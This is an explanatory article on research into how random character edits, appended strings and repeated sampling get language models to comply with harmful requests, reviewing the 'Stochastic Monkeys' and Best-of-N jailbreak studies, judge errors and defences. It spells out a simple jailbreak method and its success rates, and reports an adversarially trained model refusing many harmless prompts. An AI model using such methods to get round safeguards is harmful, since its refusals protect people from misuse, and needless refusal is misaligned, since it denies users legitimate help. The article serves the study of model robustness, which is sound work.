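# Stochastic Monkeys at Play: how random changes to a prompt weaken the safety training of language models

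## What did Vega and his coauthors test, and what did they find?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, and after that stage alone it will draft a phishing email about as readily as a thank-you note. They then use safety training, which research papers often call safety alignment, to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. They show it example requests with the answers they want, or train it to prefer the better of two answers. This gives the model a tendency to refuse, and ever since chatbots became popular, people have looked for prompts that get around that tendency, commonly called jailbreaks.

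Many published jailbreaks need either a lot of computing or a person who is good at inventing scenarios. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked what an attacker could achieve without either. They call this attacker a "stochastic monkey", a name that recalls the monkeys who hit typewriter keys at random. The monkey has only black-box access, meaning that it can send prompts and read answers but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its internal calculations. It takes a harmful request, makes 25 versions of it, each with an independent random change, and sends them all. Making these changes requires no feedback from the model and no skill at writing prompts.

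Vega and colleagues posted the paper on 5 November 2024 and revised it a month later. Their models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores below are weak evidence of how any current model would do. Models' safeguards have since come to differ widely in strength. When the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the cost of reliably getting past their safeguards varied more than a hundredfold.

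A few stray characters might matter because a model receives text as tokens rather than letters. A separate program cuts the prompt into these tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A common word such as "weather" is usually a single token. If a typo changes it to "weqther", the program has no token for the whole word, so it passes on several shorter fragments instead. A typo that a person would read straight past therefore gives the model a noticeably different input.

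The model also writes in tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt gives the same answer. Under temperature sampling it draws the next token at random, with a setting called the temperature that controls how much the draws vary. The results in this section all come from greedy decoding, where an attacker who sends an unchanged prompt 25 times simply gets the same answer 25 times. (The paper also has results under temperature sampling, where repetition alone can help the attacker.)

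### The requests, the models and the random changes

The harmful requests come from *SORRY-Bench* by Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), a benchmark of 450 prompts, ten in each of 45 classes. Xie and colleagues wanted even coverage because earlier test sets contained many prompts on a few popular topics, such as fraud and sexual content, and comparatively few on others, such as self-harm. Every prompt is an instruction, not a question.

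Interpreting the results requires knowing what the 45 classes contain. Five cover hate speech, and twenty cover help with crimes and other legal wrongs, from shoplifting to weapons and terrorism. The remaining twenty are mixed. They include extremist content and conspiracy theories, but also campaign material for a political cause, religious promotion, arguments for or against vegetarianism, and five classes of "potentially unqualified advice" on subjects such as medicine, investment, the law and car repair. Many people would want an assistant to help with some of these. Xie and colleagues expected people to disagree about which classes are acceptable, so they made the classes narrow enough that a developer could ignore the ones it considers acceptable.

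In 2024 tests of 43 models on SORRY-Bench, most gave legal advice freely, but compliance with requests about harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes averaged only 10 to 11%. The overall score counts every prompt equally, so a paragraph of legal advice adds as much as help with a violent crime. Complying with 20% of the prompts therefore doesn't mean that a model helps with a fifth of all crimes. The Stanford lab AIMS also marks the benchmark as saturated on its *SORRY-Bench* page, which generally means that a test no longer separates models well.

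Vega and colleagues ran these prompts through 17 open models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. They included models from Meta's Llama, Microsoft's Phi and Alibaba's Qwen families. Three of the 17 were defence-tuned, meaning they had extra training to withstand attacks. The researchers also separately tested GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI.

The experiment used six kinds of random augmentation, meaning changes to a prompt that are chosen at random, without feedback from the model. Three were string insertions, which add an unbroken run of random characters before the prompt, after it, or at a random point inside it. The other three were character-level augmentations, which replace, insert or delete single characters at random places. The number of characters inserted, replaced or deleted was always 5% of the prompt's length, so it was 10 for a prompt of 200 characters (about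 35 English words). A string insertion adds those ten characters together and leaves nearly all of the original wording intact. A character-level augmentation scatters the changes, so up to ten different words may contain a typo, though a person could usually still read the prompt.

### Counting a success

Seventeen models, 450 prompts, six augmentations and 25 attempts make more than a million answers, too many for people to read. The study therefore uses a judge model to label whether each answer complies with the original request. The comparison is with the original request because a model may misread a garbled word and answer some other, harmless question, which should not count as compliance.

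Xie and colleagues had already set a standard for such labels. An answer counts as compliance if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology or a warning about ethics. An answer that begins "Sure" but contains nothing useful counts as a refusal. They also measured how well automatic judges apply this standard, using 7,200 answers that six of them labelled by hand. For a small judge that they had trained on part of those labels, agreement with the human labels was 81% on Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance. That is good for an automatic judge, though it leaves room for error. They found answers harder to label when the prompt had been transformed, because models then sometimes repeat the request, write nonsense, or produce a list that only looks helpful.

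Vega and colleagues define success for a whole set of attempts at one prompt. Write $p$ for the original prompt, $p_1, \dots, p_k$ for its $k$ randomly changed versions and $f(p_i)$ for the model's answer to version $i$. The judge $J$ gives 1 if an answer complies with $p$ and 0 if it does not. The attempts achieve $(k, \gamma)$-success when

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J\big(p, f(p_i)\big) > \gamma .$$

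An augmentation succeeds on a prompt if the share of compliant answers is more than a threshold $\gamma$. Its success rate is the percentage of the 450 prompts on which it succeeds. For $k = 25$, a threshold of 0 requires at least one compliant answer, a threshold of 0.04 (one answer in 25) requires at least two, and a threshold of 0.08 (two in 25) requires at least three.

An attacker needs only one compliant answer, but requiring two or three helps guard against errors by the judge, which has 25 chances to make a mistake when there are 25 answers. Vega and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels for 1,220 sets of 25 answers. With no threshold, the false positive rate for random editing (the augmentation that replaces characters) was 19.7%, meaning that the judge wrongly marked about one in five of the unsuccessful sets as successful. Most of the gains in the table below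 are smaller than this error rate.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how low an error rate could produce the 19.7%. If the judge mislabels each refusal independently with probability $e$, the chance of at least one mistake in 25 answers is $1 - (1 - e)^{25}$, which reaches 19.7% when $e$ is just under 0.9%. So a judge that is right about refusals 99% of the time would still produce this many false alarms. With the same $e$, the chance of two or more mistakes falls to about 2%, and the chance of three or more to about 0.1%. Real mistakes probably cluster, since a request that leads the judge to mislabel one refusal is likely to lead it to mislabel another, so the thresholds probably worked less well than these figures suggest. Requiring a second or third compliant answer is still a sensible correction, but it means that a prompt with a single genuine compliant answer among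 the 25 now counts as a failure for the attacker.

### Results under greedy decoding

The table gives each model's success rate for the unchanged prompt (the baseline) and the gain, in percentage points, from the augmentation that did best on that model.

| Model | Baseline (%) | Best gain (points) | Success rate with best augmentation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1 | +14.7 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6 | +16.4 | 40.0 |
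| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0 | +11.6 | 25.6 |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7 | +21.3 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7 | +21.6 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o | 34.9 | +9.3 | 44.2 |

Random changes nearly doubled the number of prompts that Llama 2 7B complied with, adding about 66 of the 450, and more than doubled it for Phi 3 Small. Sampling error on a rate from 450 prompts is roughly two points, so chance does not explain even the smallest gain here. The figures slightly overstate an attacker's success because they use the best of six augmentations for each model, picked after the fact, and a real attacker would have to pick one beforehand. That probably matters little, since scattering ten typos through a prompt (character-level augmentation) usually weakened refusals more than inserting ten random characters in one place (string insertion).

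The baseline is a poor predictor of a model's gain. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 3 Small start within three points of each other, yet Phi's gain is almost twice as large. Phi 3 Small and Qwen 2 7B have nearly the same gain from very different starting points. Because Qwen refused fewer prompts at first, its net gain is a larger share of those refusals, about 40%, compared with about 26% for Phi 3 Small and only 13 or 14% for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o.

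GPT-4o is hard to rank by safety because its baseline is higher than that of all three Llama models in the table, but its gain is the smallest. Some of that baseline surely reflects OpenAI's policy. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o mostly answered requests for advice on adult topics, which earlier OpenAI models had mostly refused, and that this matched the behaviour guidelines OpenAI published in May 2024. A model that complies because its developer wants it to has not failed. The gain is better evidence of a weakness than the baseline, since the request stays the same and only a few random characters change. It is still imperfect evidence, because in a contested class such as political persuasion the first refusal may itself have been a borderline decision.

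Earlier work by Xie and colleagues gave some sign that typos matter. They rewrote their 450 prompts in 20 ways, one of which added misspellings, and recorded a single answer per prompt. Misspellings raised compliance by 7 points for Llama 3 8B, 5 for GPT-4o and 12 for Google's Gemma 7B, but by only 1 for the larger Llama 3 70B, and they lowered it by 2 for Vicuna 7B. Most of these effects are smaller than the gains from 25 random changes, but the two studies differ in more than the number of attempts. Xie and colleagues used temperature sampling, and their misspellings were not random draws at a fixed rate.

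Small changes in wording can have a similar effect. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), an exploratory study of two models from the GPT-4 series, reworded requests slightly without changing their meaning. Both models refused more than 94% of the time overall, but for about a third of the prompts that had been refused, at least one variation led to compliance. Rewording fairly often overcame refusals to produce written material such as ransomware notes, but never refusals to produce working malware. The success rates in the table are averages over 45 very different classes, so they could easily hide such a pattern.

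Vega and colleagues compared random changes, which only add typos to a prompt, with two more elaborate attacks. The elaborate attacks generally scored higher, but surprisingly, one of them did worse than random changes on both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Model size, quantization and the system prompt

Within a model family, larger versions were not consistently more or less vulnerable to random changes than smaller ones. One might expect them to be less vulnerable, since they are better at reading garbled text and have more capacity to learn when to refuse.

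Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, also had uneven effects. In a 4-bit version, for example, each weight can take only one of sixteen values, and the file shrinks to about a quarter of its original size. Most people who run open models on a laptop or phone use quantized versions. Quantization could plausibly damage safety training because it changes every weight slightly.

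Later work has not found a simple rule either. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their own 4-bit copies. The copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. The copy of Qwen 2.5 3B showed no clear change on those prompts, but it was more likely than the original to continue a harmful answer when Kaya supplied the opening words. The third model, Qwen 3 4B, did not shift significantly in either test. Kaya then made random changes of the same size to the weights of the two affected models, and the average effect was close to zero. The direction of each shift therefore depended on the particular rounding errors in that copy, not just on their size. If that holds more widely, each quantized copy would have to be tested to find out whether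 it is easier to sway than the original, because there is no general answer.

Kaya also measured how unstable individual labels are. Using an 8-bit copy of a model, which is almost indistinguishable from the original on ordinary text, changed the judge's label on 3 to 10% of prompts, depending on the model. The changes roughly cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful answers barely moved. Kaya supplied the opening of the answer in this test, which leaves many replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing. The figures would therefore not apply directly to the prompts that Vega and his coauthors used.

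The system prompt had a clearer effect. A system prompt is a block of instructions that a service's operator places before the user's message, and Vega and colleagues tried one that encourages safe behaviour. With it, the baseline of Llama 3 8B fell from 23.6% to 9.1%, and the largest gain from random changes fell from 16.4 to 10.7 points. The model therefore complied with 19.8% of the prompts after random changes, less than the 23.6% it complied with when the prompts were unchanged and it had no safety instructions. But random changes had a larger relative effect with the system prompt. They more than doubled the success rate, compared with an increase of about 70% without it.

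## Do the changed characters matter, or only the repeated attempts?

Under greedy decoding, the unchanged prompt always gets the same answer, while its 25 changed versions can get 25 different ones. The 16-point gain for Llama 3 8B could therefore mean that typos weaken refusals, or that the model is nearly as likely to comply as to refuse on some requests, so any way of getting new answers will eventually produce compliance.

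Temperature sampling helps separate these explanations, because the unchanged prompt then gets 25 different answers too. Vega and colleagues ran this comparison on eight of the open models in their study, at temperatures of 0.7 (a common setting) and 1.0.

### Giving the unchanged prompt 25 answers

Repeated attempts were effective even without changed characters. For Llama 3 8B, the success rate of the unchanged prompt rose from 23.6% under greedy decoding to 38.7% at temperature 0.7 and 44.9% at temperature 1.0. The best random augmentation had reached only 40.0% under greedy decoding. The table covers the five safety-trained models in the comparison, and its gains are averages over the three character-level augmentations.

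| Model | Unchanged prompt, greedy (%) | Unchanged prompt, temperature 1.0 (%) | Gain at 1.0, calibrated thresholds (points) | Gain at 1.0, one compliant answer enough for all (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1 | 26.0 | +4.4 | +14.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6 | 44.9 | −0.3 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0 | 34.0 | −13.4 | −6.3 |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7 | 40.0 | +3.8 | +20.0 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7 | 77.3 | −3.5 | +4.2 |

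The paper describes the unchanged-prompt figures inconsistently. According to the caption of the results table, they are success rates for a single answer, but according to the method section, the unchanged prompt also got 25 answers. The method section is almost certainly right, because if the caption were right, 25 attempts with a random string at the end of the prompt would succeed less often than one attempt without it on all eight models.

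The two columns of gains differ because of the thresholds that Vega and colleagues use to offset judge errors. They require three compliant answers out of 25 when the augmentation replaces characters, two when it inserts or deletes them, and only one when the prompt is unchanged. This lower threshold for the unchanged prompt was harmless under greedy decoding, where the judge could misjudge only one distinct answer. At temperature 1.0 the judge could misjudge any of 25 answers, but the threshold is still one, so the calibrated comparison favours the unchanged prompt.

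Requiring one compliant answer in every case removes that bias but brings back the judge's false positives, at a rate of 16 to 20% for the character-level augmentations. The paper reports 2.4% for unchanged prompts, but this appears to be the error rate for one answer repeated 25 times. The rate for 25 different answers to an unchanged prompt is probably higher, by an unknown amount.

A rough correction, which is not in the paper, shows how much this matters. Suppose that a share $t$ of prompts truly yield at least one compliant answer. With a false positive rate $a$ and a false negative rate $b$, the judge will report a success rate of

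$$r = t(1-b) + (1-t)\,a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b}.$$

For Llama 3 8B at temperature 1.0, correcting with the published error rates gives an average of 45 to 47% for the character-level augmentations, whichever threshold is used. The corrected figure for the unchanged prompt is 47% with its own published error rates, but 38% if the judge misclassifies sampled answers as often as it did answers to prompts with a random string at the end. The true gain from changing characters could therefore be anywhere from about −3 to +9 points.

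Random strings placed before or after the prompt need one compliant answer to count as a success, as the unchanged prompt does, and they lowered the success rate on all eight models at both temperatures. Their small gains under greedy decoding seem to come entirely from getting more than one answer. The changed characters probably do matter for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Phi 3 Small. On these models, deleting characters beat the unchanged prompt by 4 to 7 points at temperature 1.0, even though deletion needed two compliant answers and the unchanged prompt needed one.

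For Llama 3.1 8B, sampling at temperature 1.0 more than doubled the success rate of the unchanged prompt, but the success rate with deletion was about 25% at every temperature. This is strange, because sampling should help the changed prompts at least a little. The paper does not explain it, so the large negative gain should be treated with some caution.

Vega and colleagues conclude that sampling tends to make models safer against random changes, and suggest that offering customers greedy decoding may raise the risk. They seem to confuse the gain from the changes with the success rate. The gain shrinks under sampling mainly because the unchanged prompt succeeds more often. With deletion, Llama 3 8B complied with 48.9% of the prompts at temperature 1.0 and 40.0% under greedy decoding.

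### A study in which changes clearly beat repetition

A month after the first version of that paper, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar experiment with a much clearer result. The researchers tried up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, at temperature 1. The version presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 adds OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to the models on which the method worked.

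Their comparison with plain resampling used 500 attempts. Random changes succeeded on 56% of requests for GPT-4o, 22 times the rate for unchanged requests. They succeeded on 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, each 3.5 times the rate for unchanged requests. The labels for GPT-4o and Claude look swapped, since the paper's cost table gives 66% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude at 500 attempts. If so, the 22-fold improvement was on Claude. Either way, the figures imply that 500 plain repetitions succeeded on only about 2.5% of the requests for one of these two models and 19% for the other.

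The changes also worked when there was hardly any randomness in the answers. When Hughes and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which is close to greedy decoding, repeating an unchanged request achieved almost nothing on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, but changed requests still succeeded often. Their success rate after 10,000 attempts was only 0.7% lower than at temperature 1 for Claude 3 Opus, though it was 27.7% lower for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

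Hughes and colleagues then took changed prompts that had succeeded once and sent each one 100 more times. At temperature 1, these prompts worked again about 30% of the time on average, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers stress that the prompts are unreliable, and they attribute the method's success to randomness in the system rather than to finding wordings that work dependably.

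But 30% is also far too high for the wording to be irrelevant. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, half of the requests had not succeeded after 250 attempts, so their average success rate per attempt, across all changed versions, was probably well below 1%. If every version of a request were equally likely to succeed, versions that had worked once would work again at that same low rate. Easy requests raise the 46% figure, but they probably don't explain a gap this large. At temperature 0, most of the successful prompts either kept working or kept failing, as one would expect if the exact characters mattered.

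The two studies probably disagreed partly because Hughes and colleagues made stronger changes to the prompts. Vega and colleagues altered 5% of the characters. Hughes and colleagues altered about 6%, and also shuffled letters inside most of the longer words and randomised much of the capitalisation. When Vega and colleagues raised their proportion to 7.5% and 10%, the gains from character-level augmentations tended to grow, while those from string insertions barely changed. But they ran that test only under greedy decoding, so it does not show how stronger changes would compare with resampling.

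The choice of requests probably matters as much. A single unchanged request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro, whereas the lowest SORRY-Bench baseline in the table above is 14%. On the more contested SORRY-Bench requests, a few more draws can easily get a model to answer. When refusal is nearly certain, 25 more draws from the same prompt change little, so the input has to change.

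The models differ too, and no model appears in both resampling comparisons. Vega and colleagues tested GPT-4o only under greedy decoding.

Judge errors are less likely to explain the large gains in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, because the researchers read every answer that the judge flagged. Their standard for success was fairly low, since even an incomplete answer counted if it contained relevant information. If the judge wrongly flagged an answer, the run could end early, which would make the reported success rates too low.

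### How much do versions of the same prompt differ?

The value of changing a prompt depends partly on how much the success rate varies between its versions. Suppose half of the versions succeed on 20% of attempts and the other half never succeed. If someone picks one version at random and samples 25 answers to it, the chance of at least one success is about 50%, because half the time the chosen version never works. If each of the 25 answers comes from a fresh version, the chance is 93%, even though the average success rate per attempt is 10% in both cases.

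In general, write $p_a$ for the per-attempt rate of version $a$. With $N$ random versions and $M$ answers to each, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - \Big(\mathbb{E}_a\big[(1-p_a)^M\big]\Big)^{N}.$$

For a fixed total of $N \times M$ answers, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is highest when every answer comes from a new version of the prompt. If all versions have the same rate of unsafe answers, the split between $N$ and $M$ makes no difference. Varying $N$ and $M$ separately can therefore measure how much the changes themselves contribute.

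In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) did this on a large scale. For each of 400 harmful requests, Biroli made 100 changed versions and sampled 300 answers to each, or 12 million answers per model. Biroli ran the full experiment on two Qwen 2.5 models and smaller ones on three other models. For most of the changes, Biroli added random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens before processing them, rather than introducing typos. This requires access to the model's weights but allows very fine control over the size of a change.

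Versions of the same prompt differed a lot in their per-attempt rate, and the difference could be detected in the model's internal state before it had written anything. Biroli trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in that state, on the last token of each changed prompt. The probe predicted how far each version's rate lay above or below the average for the same prompt, on a logarithmic scale, so differences in difficulty between requests could not raise its score. On prompts held out from training, it explained 69% of the variance for Qwen 2.5 3B ($R^2$ = 0.69).

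The best probes for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better, at 0.70 and 0.76. The best probe for Gemma 2 9B reached only 0.19, partly because Biroli sampled just 32 answers per version, which made the measured rates noisy. In every model, a probe on the embeddings explained nothing, and the best results came from states 80 to 95% of the way through the network. Whatever makes one version more likely to succeed therefore emerges as the model processes the prompt.

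This correlation could have another cause, so Biroli also changed the noise deliberately. For 30 prompts, a small shift in the direction that the probe associated with compliance raised the rate of flagged answers from 5.6% to 16.4%. A small shift in the opposite direction lowered the rate to 2.2%, while larger shifts in a random direction left it almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the particular change to the input affects the outcome, at least for noise of this kind.

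The evidence for typos is more limited. In an appendix, Biroli repeated the two-number experiment on Qwen 2.5 3B with character changes like those of Hughes and colleagues, using 100 prompts, 100 versions of each and 200 answers per version. The same statistical model fitted well, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points in the success rate. Its fitted values imply that, for a typical prompt, half of the versions have a per-attempt success rate below about 0.2%, while the average is about 1.5%. A minority of versions accounts for most of the successes, so the choice of characters seems to matter here too. Biroli did not report a probe trained on character changes.

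These results may also explain why Vega and colleagues found gains on some models and losses on others. Typos make versions of a prompt differ in how often they succeed, which helps the attacker, but they can also lower the average success rate, for instance by making the model misunderstand the request. If the unchanged prompt already succeeds fairly often, the lower average may outweigh the benefit of variety.

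### Judge errors over many attempts

Biroli's main figures rely on labels from Granite Guardian, a small model trained to detect harmful text. Biroli's own audit showed that this is a serious weakness. Biroli hand-labelled 500 answers from a run with 10,000 versions of each prompt, without seeing the judges' verdicts. Only 14% of the answers that Granite Guardian flagged were harmful. The judge that comes with HarmBench was right about 79% of the answers it flagged, but it missed more of the harmful answers than Granite Guardian did.

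Granite Guardian flagged about 4.4% of all answers, so it wrongly flagged nearly 4%. If such errors were independent, a set of 25 harmless answers would contain at least one false alarm about 60% of the time. Vega and colleagues used a different judge with a much lower error rate, but the same calculation applies to any test that counts a single flagged answer as a success.

The probe's $R^2$ of 0.69 may therefore partly measure how well a model's state predicts Granite Guardian's mistakes. The evidence from the deliberate shifts is stronger, because the rates still moved in the expected directions with the HarmBench judge's labels, although they were much lower. The small shift away from compliance reduced the rate from 0.73% to 0.14%, and a larger shift towards compliance raised it to 1.8%.

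Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) had already warned about this problem in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. They recommended checking flagged answers by hand, particularly in tests with many attempts, and criticised the habit of testing only under greedy decoding, since deployed chatbots normally sample their answers.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, from four models and five kinds of attack. People considered only 22% of them harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers, but this overstates their general error rate because the selection excludes the easy cases, the plain refusals that the first judge had correctly dismissed. Still, an attack with thousands of attempts finds the hard cases, and Schwinn and colleagues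 concluded that Best-of-N benefits disproportionately from judge errors. This criticism applies less to the original results of Hughes and colleagues, who removed false alarms by hand, than to later studies that rely on a judge alone.

A judge that samples its verdicts may also label the same answer differently from one run to the next. *The Great Pretender* (2026) studies this variation together with the randomness of the answers.

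Schwinn and colleagues found that requiring several flagged answers per request made evaluations more reliable. This supports the thresholds that Vega and colleagues chose for changed prompts. A fair temperature comparison would also have required them to calibrate a threshold for 25 sampled answers to the unchanged prompt.

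## Does the result show that safety training generalises poorly?

On some models, randomly changing characters in a prompt seems to weaken refusals even after allowing for repeated attempts. One explanation is that safety training is shallow, but researchers use "shallow" to describe two different problems, and the experiment is much better evidence for one than the other.

Safety training can generalise poorly in the sense that the model learns to refuse too narrow a range of inputs. Its general training text contains plenty of misspellings, foreign languages and odd formats, but its safety training covers far fewer of them. It may therefore understand an unusual version of a request without refusing it. Wei and colleagues called this mismatched generalisation in 2023. Random typos test for it quite directly, because they change how a request is written, usually without changing its meaning.

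In the other sense, safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested Llama 2 7B on 330 harmful instructions, and 96% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model from before safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions, but to only 16% when they started each answer with "I cannot". A model can therefore get most of the benefit of safety training by learning to open with a refusal. The next-token probabilities of the two versions also differed much more at the first few tokens of harmful answers than later on.

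Typos are only indirect evidence of this second problem, since they change the request and not the answer. The problem could explain why such small changes have a large effect. If a model is 52% likely to open with a refusal and 48% likely to open with compliance, a three-point shift is enough to make it open with compliance under greedy decoding, and the rest of the answer follows from the opening. But this doesn't explain why typos would shift the probabilities towards compliance.

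### How a typo could weaken a refusal

Vega and colleagues suggest mismatched generalisation as an explanation. Changing a character changes the tokens the model receives. The model can still interpret the request, but it is less likely to refuse because the new token sequence is unlike anything in the safety-training data.

A typo changes the tokens because of how the software works. The meaning of the request must also survive in every genuine success, because the judge compares each answer with the original request. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) may help explain why the meaning usually survives. In tests on reasoning problems, typos did the most harm when they damaged information that nothing else in the prompt could replace, such as the numbers in a maths problem. Most misspelt words are easier to guess from context.

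The evidence that unfamiliar tokens weaken refusals is less direct. On Llama 3 8B, character-level augmentations gained 12.1 points on average, while string insertions gained 1.8. The hypothesis predicts this gap, because scattered typos break up many words, while an inserted string breaks up at most one. It would also explain why changing more than 5% of the characters tended to increase the gains from typos but not the gains from inserted strings.

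The paper's data also allow a cleaner comparison between adding a random string after the prompt and inserting one at a random point inside it. Both add the same number of characters, but the inserted string usually splits a word. If one compliant answer counts as a success, inserting the string raised the success rate more on all eight models with published figures. On Phi 3 Small, for example, the rate rose by 17.6 points, compared with 6.2 when the string came at the end. The judge's false positive rates for the two are almost identical (12.9% and 12.5%), so they are unlikely to explain the difference.

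All of these results would also make sense if typos worked in some other way, such as by obscuring the words that mark a request as harmful. Vega and colleagues did not test the mechanism, and they leave why refusals are so brittle to future work. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) report the most relevant test in *Adversarial Tokenization*. Three models refused less when they received the same text as unusual tokens, although the evidence for randomly chosen tokens covers only one request. This makes the hypothesis more plausible, because no word in the text had changed.

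The models without explicit safety training provide little evidence either way on whether safety training causes the gap between typos and inserted strings. If it does, these models should not show the gap. Mistral 7B fits this prediction fairly well, with gains of 20.4 points for typos and 17.6 for strings, but it complied with 65% of the unchanged prompts, which left less room for a gap to appear. Vicuna 7B had gains of 18.6 and 10.0, a gap as wide as on some safety-trained models.

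### Were many refusals already close calls?

The result could also be explained without any failure to generalise. Many SORRY-Bench prompts are contested, and the safety-trained models in the first table complied with 14 to 47% of the prompts before any changes were made. Many of the refusals may also have been close calls. If so, any random change would turn some refusals into compliance, and trying 25 changes would turn more.

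To see how strong this effect could be, suppose that random changes push a model towards compliance and towards refusal equally often, with normally distributed strength. Let $m$ be the distance between a refusal and the point at which the model would comply, measured in standard deviations of the disturbance. The chance that at least one of 25 changes produces compliance is

$$1 - \Phi(m)^{25},$$

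where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 99% for $m = 1$, 44% for $m = 2$ and 3% for $m = 3$. So 25 attempts overturn nearly every close call, even though the changes do not favour compliance at all.

Zephyr 7B, another model without explicit safety training, shows this pattern. It complied with 85.6% of the unchanged prompts. When Vega and colleagues added random five-character strings to the end of the prompts, the average share of compliant answers fell slightly, to 83.1%, but 93.8% of the prompts got at least one compliant answer in 25 attempts. The higher success rate therefore came purely from variation between attempts. The paper doesn't give such averages for typos.

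The misspelling test by Xie and colleagues is closer to such an average because it used one answer per prompt. In that test, compliance rose by 7 points for Llama 3 8B. Even this rise is ambiguous, because when a model already refuses most prompts, a change that is equally likely to flip a refusal or a compliant answer can turn more refusals into compliance than the reverse.

Close calls seem to be common. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 unchanged harmful prompts to four models, 20 times each, with different temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts got answers with different labels (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). On Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers got the same label. None of the self-harm requests were unstable, but there were only 15, and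 Larsen sorted prompts into categories by keyword.

Even at temperature 0, where repeated answers should be identical, 5 to 12% of the prompts changed label. Larsen attributes this partly to the judge and partly to tiny rounding differences in the hardware. It is unsurprising that a typo can overturn a refusal if rounding differences can.

But close calls probably don't explain the whole result, because heavier changes can also work on requests that a model reliably refuses. Hughes and colleagues used such changes to get one leading model to answer many requests that it had refused throughout hundreds of unchanged repetitions.

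Data on individual prompts could settle how much each explanation contributes. The data would need to include each prompt's class, the number of compliant answers to 25 changed versions, and the number among 25 sampled answers to the unchanged version. If the new successes were mostly campaign material and legal advice that the model sometimes also gives in response to the unchanged prompt, that would point to close calls. If they included clearly dangerous requests that never succeed unchanged, that would be strong evidence of poor generalisation. Vega and colleagues labelled 25 answers per changed prompt, but their tables give only totals over all 450 prompts. Close calls probably account for much of the gain under greedy decoding, since resampling the unchanged prompt did about as well as typos on several models.

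### Models with extra training against attacks

The defence-tuned models provide another test of generalisation, because their extra training did not include random typos. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B had versions with circuit breaking. This method trains a model so that its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing and generating text, move away from patterns that lead to harmful text. Zephyr 7B had a version with adversarial training, in which a model is trained to refuse requests that contain an attack.

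The table gives success rates under greedy decoding. The odds are successes per failure, and the last column shows how much random deletion multiplied the odds.

| Model | Unchanged prompt (%) | Random deletion (%) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6 | 40.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 9.4 | 18.4 | 2.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 85.1 | 3.0 |
| Mistral 7B with circuit breaking | 13.5 | 34.2 | 3.3 |
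| Zephyr 7B | 85.6 | 96.2 | 4.3 |
| Zephyr 7B with adversarial training | 62.0 | 86.4 | 3.9 |

Circuit breaking helped a lot. With it, Llama 3 8B complied with fewer prompts after random deletion than the original model did when the prompts were unchanged. But deletion still roughly doubled how often the model complied, and its effect on the odds of compliance was the same as in the original model. This is what one would expect if circuit breaking made refusals firmer in general without making them less sensitive to typos.

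Adversarial training protected this version of Zephyr more against long random strings than against short ones. Its developers had trained it against optimised strings of gibberish at the end of the prompt, always 20 tokens long. Vega and colleagues tested it with random strings of 5 to 50 characters, counting one compliant answer in 25 as a success. At 25 characters, or about 22 tokens, the training cut the success rate by 68.7 points, from 94.2% to 25.5%. The reduction was 75.1 points at 50 characters but only 23.3 points at 5 characters. Image classifiers usually show the opposite pattern, with adversarial training protecting them only against changes milder than those in training.

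The likely reason is that the model learned to refuse whenever a prompt contained a long run of gibberish. It complied with 62.0% of the harmful prompts when they had no added string, but only 25.5% when they had a 25-character string, even though the prompts with a string had 25 chances to succeed. It also began to refuse harmless requests. On 80 ordinary prompts with a 25-character string at the end, average compliance fell from 84.9% to 44.7%, and many of the refusals repeated the exact sentence from its adversarial training.

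The results for typos also suggest that adversarial training generalises poorly. It lowered the success rate by 26.9 points when random characters replaced some of the originals and by 23.1 points when random characters were inserted, but by only 9.8 points when characters were deleted, which adds no strange symbols. This is the paper's clearest evidence of poor generalisation, though it concerns one unusual defence rather than ordinary safety training.

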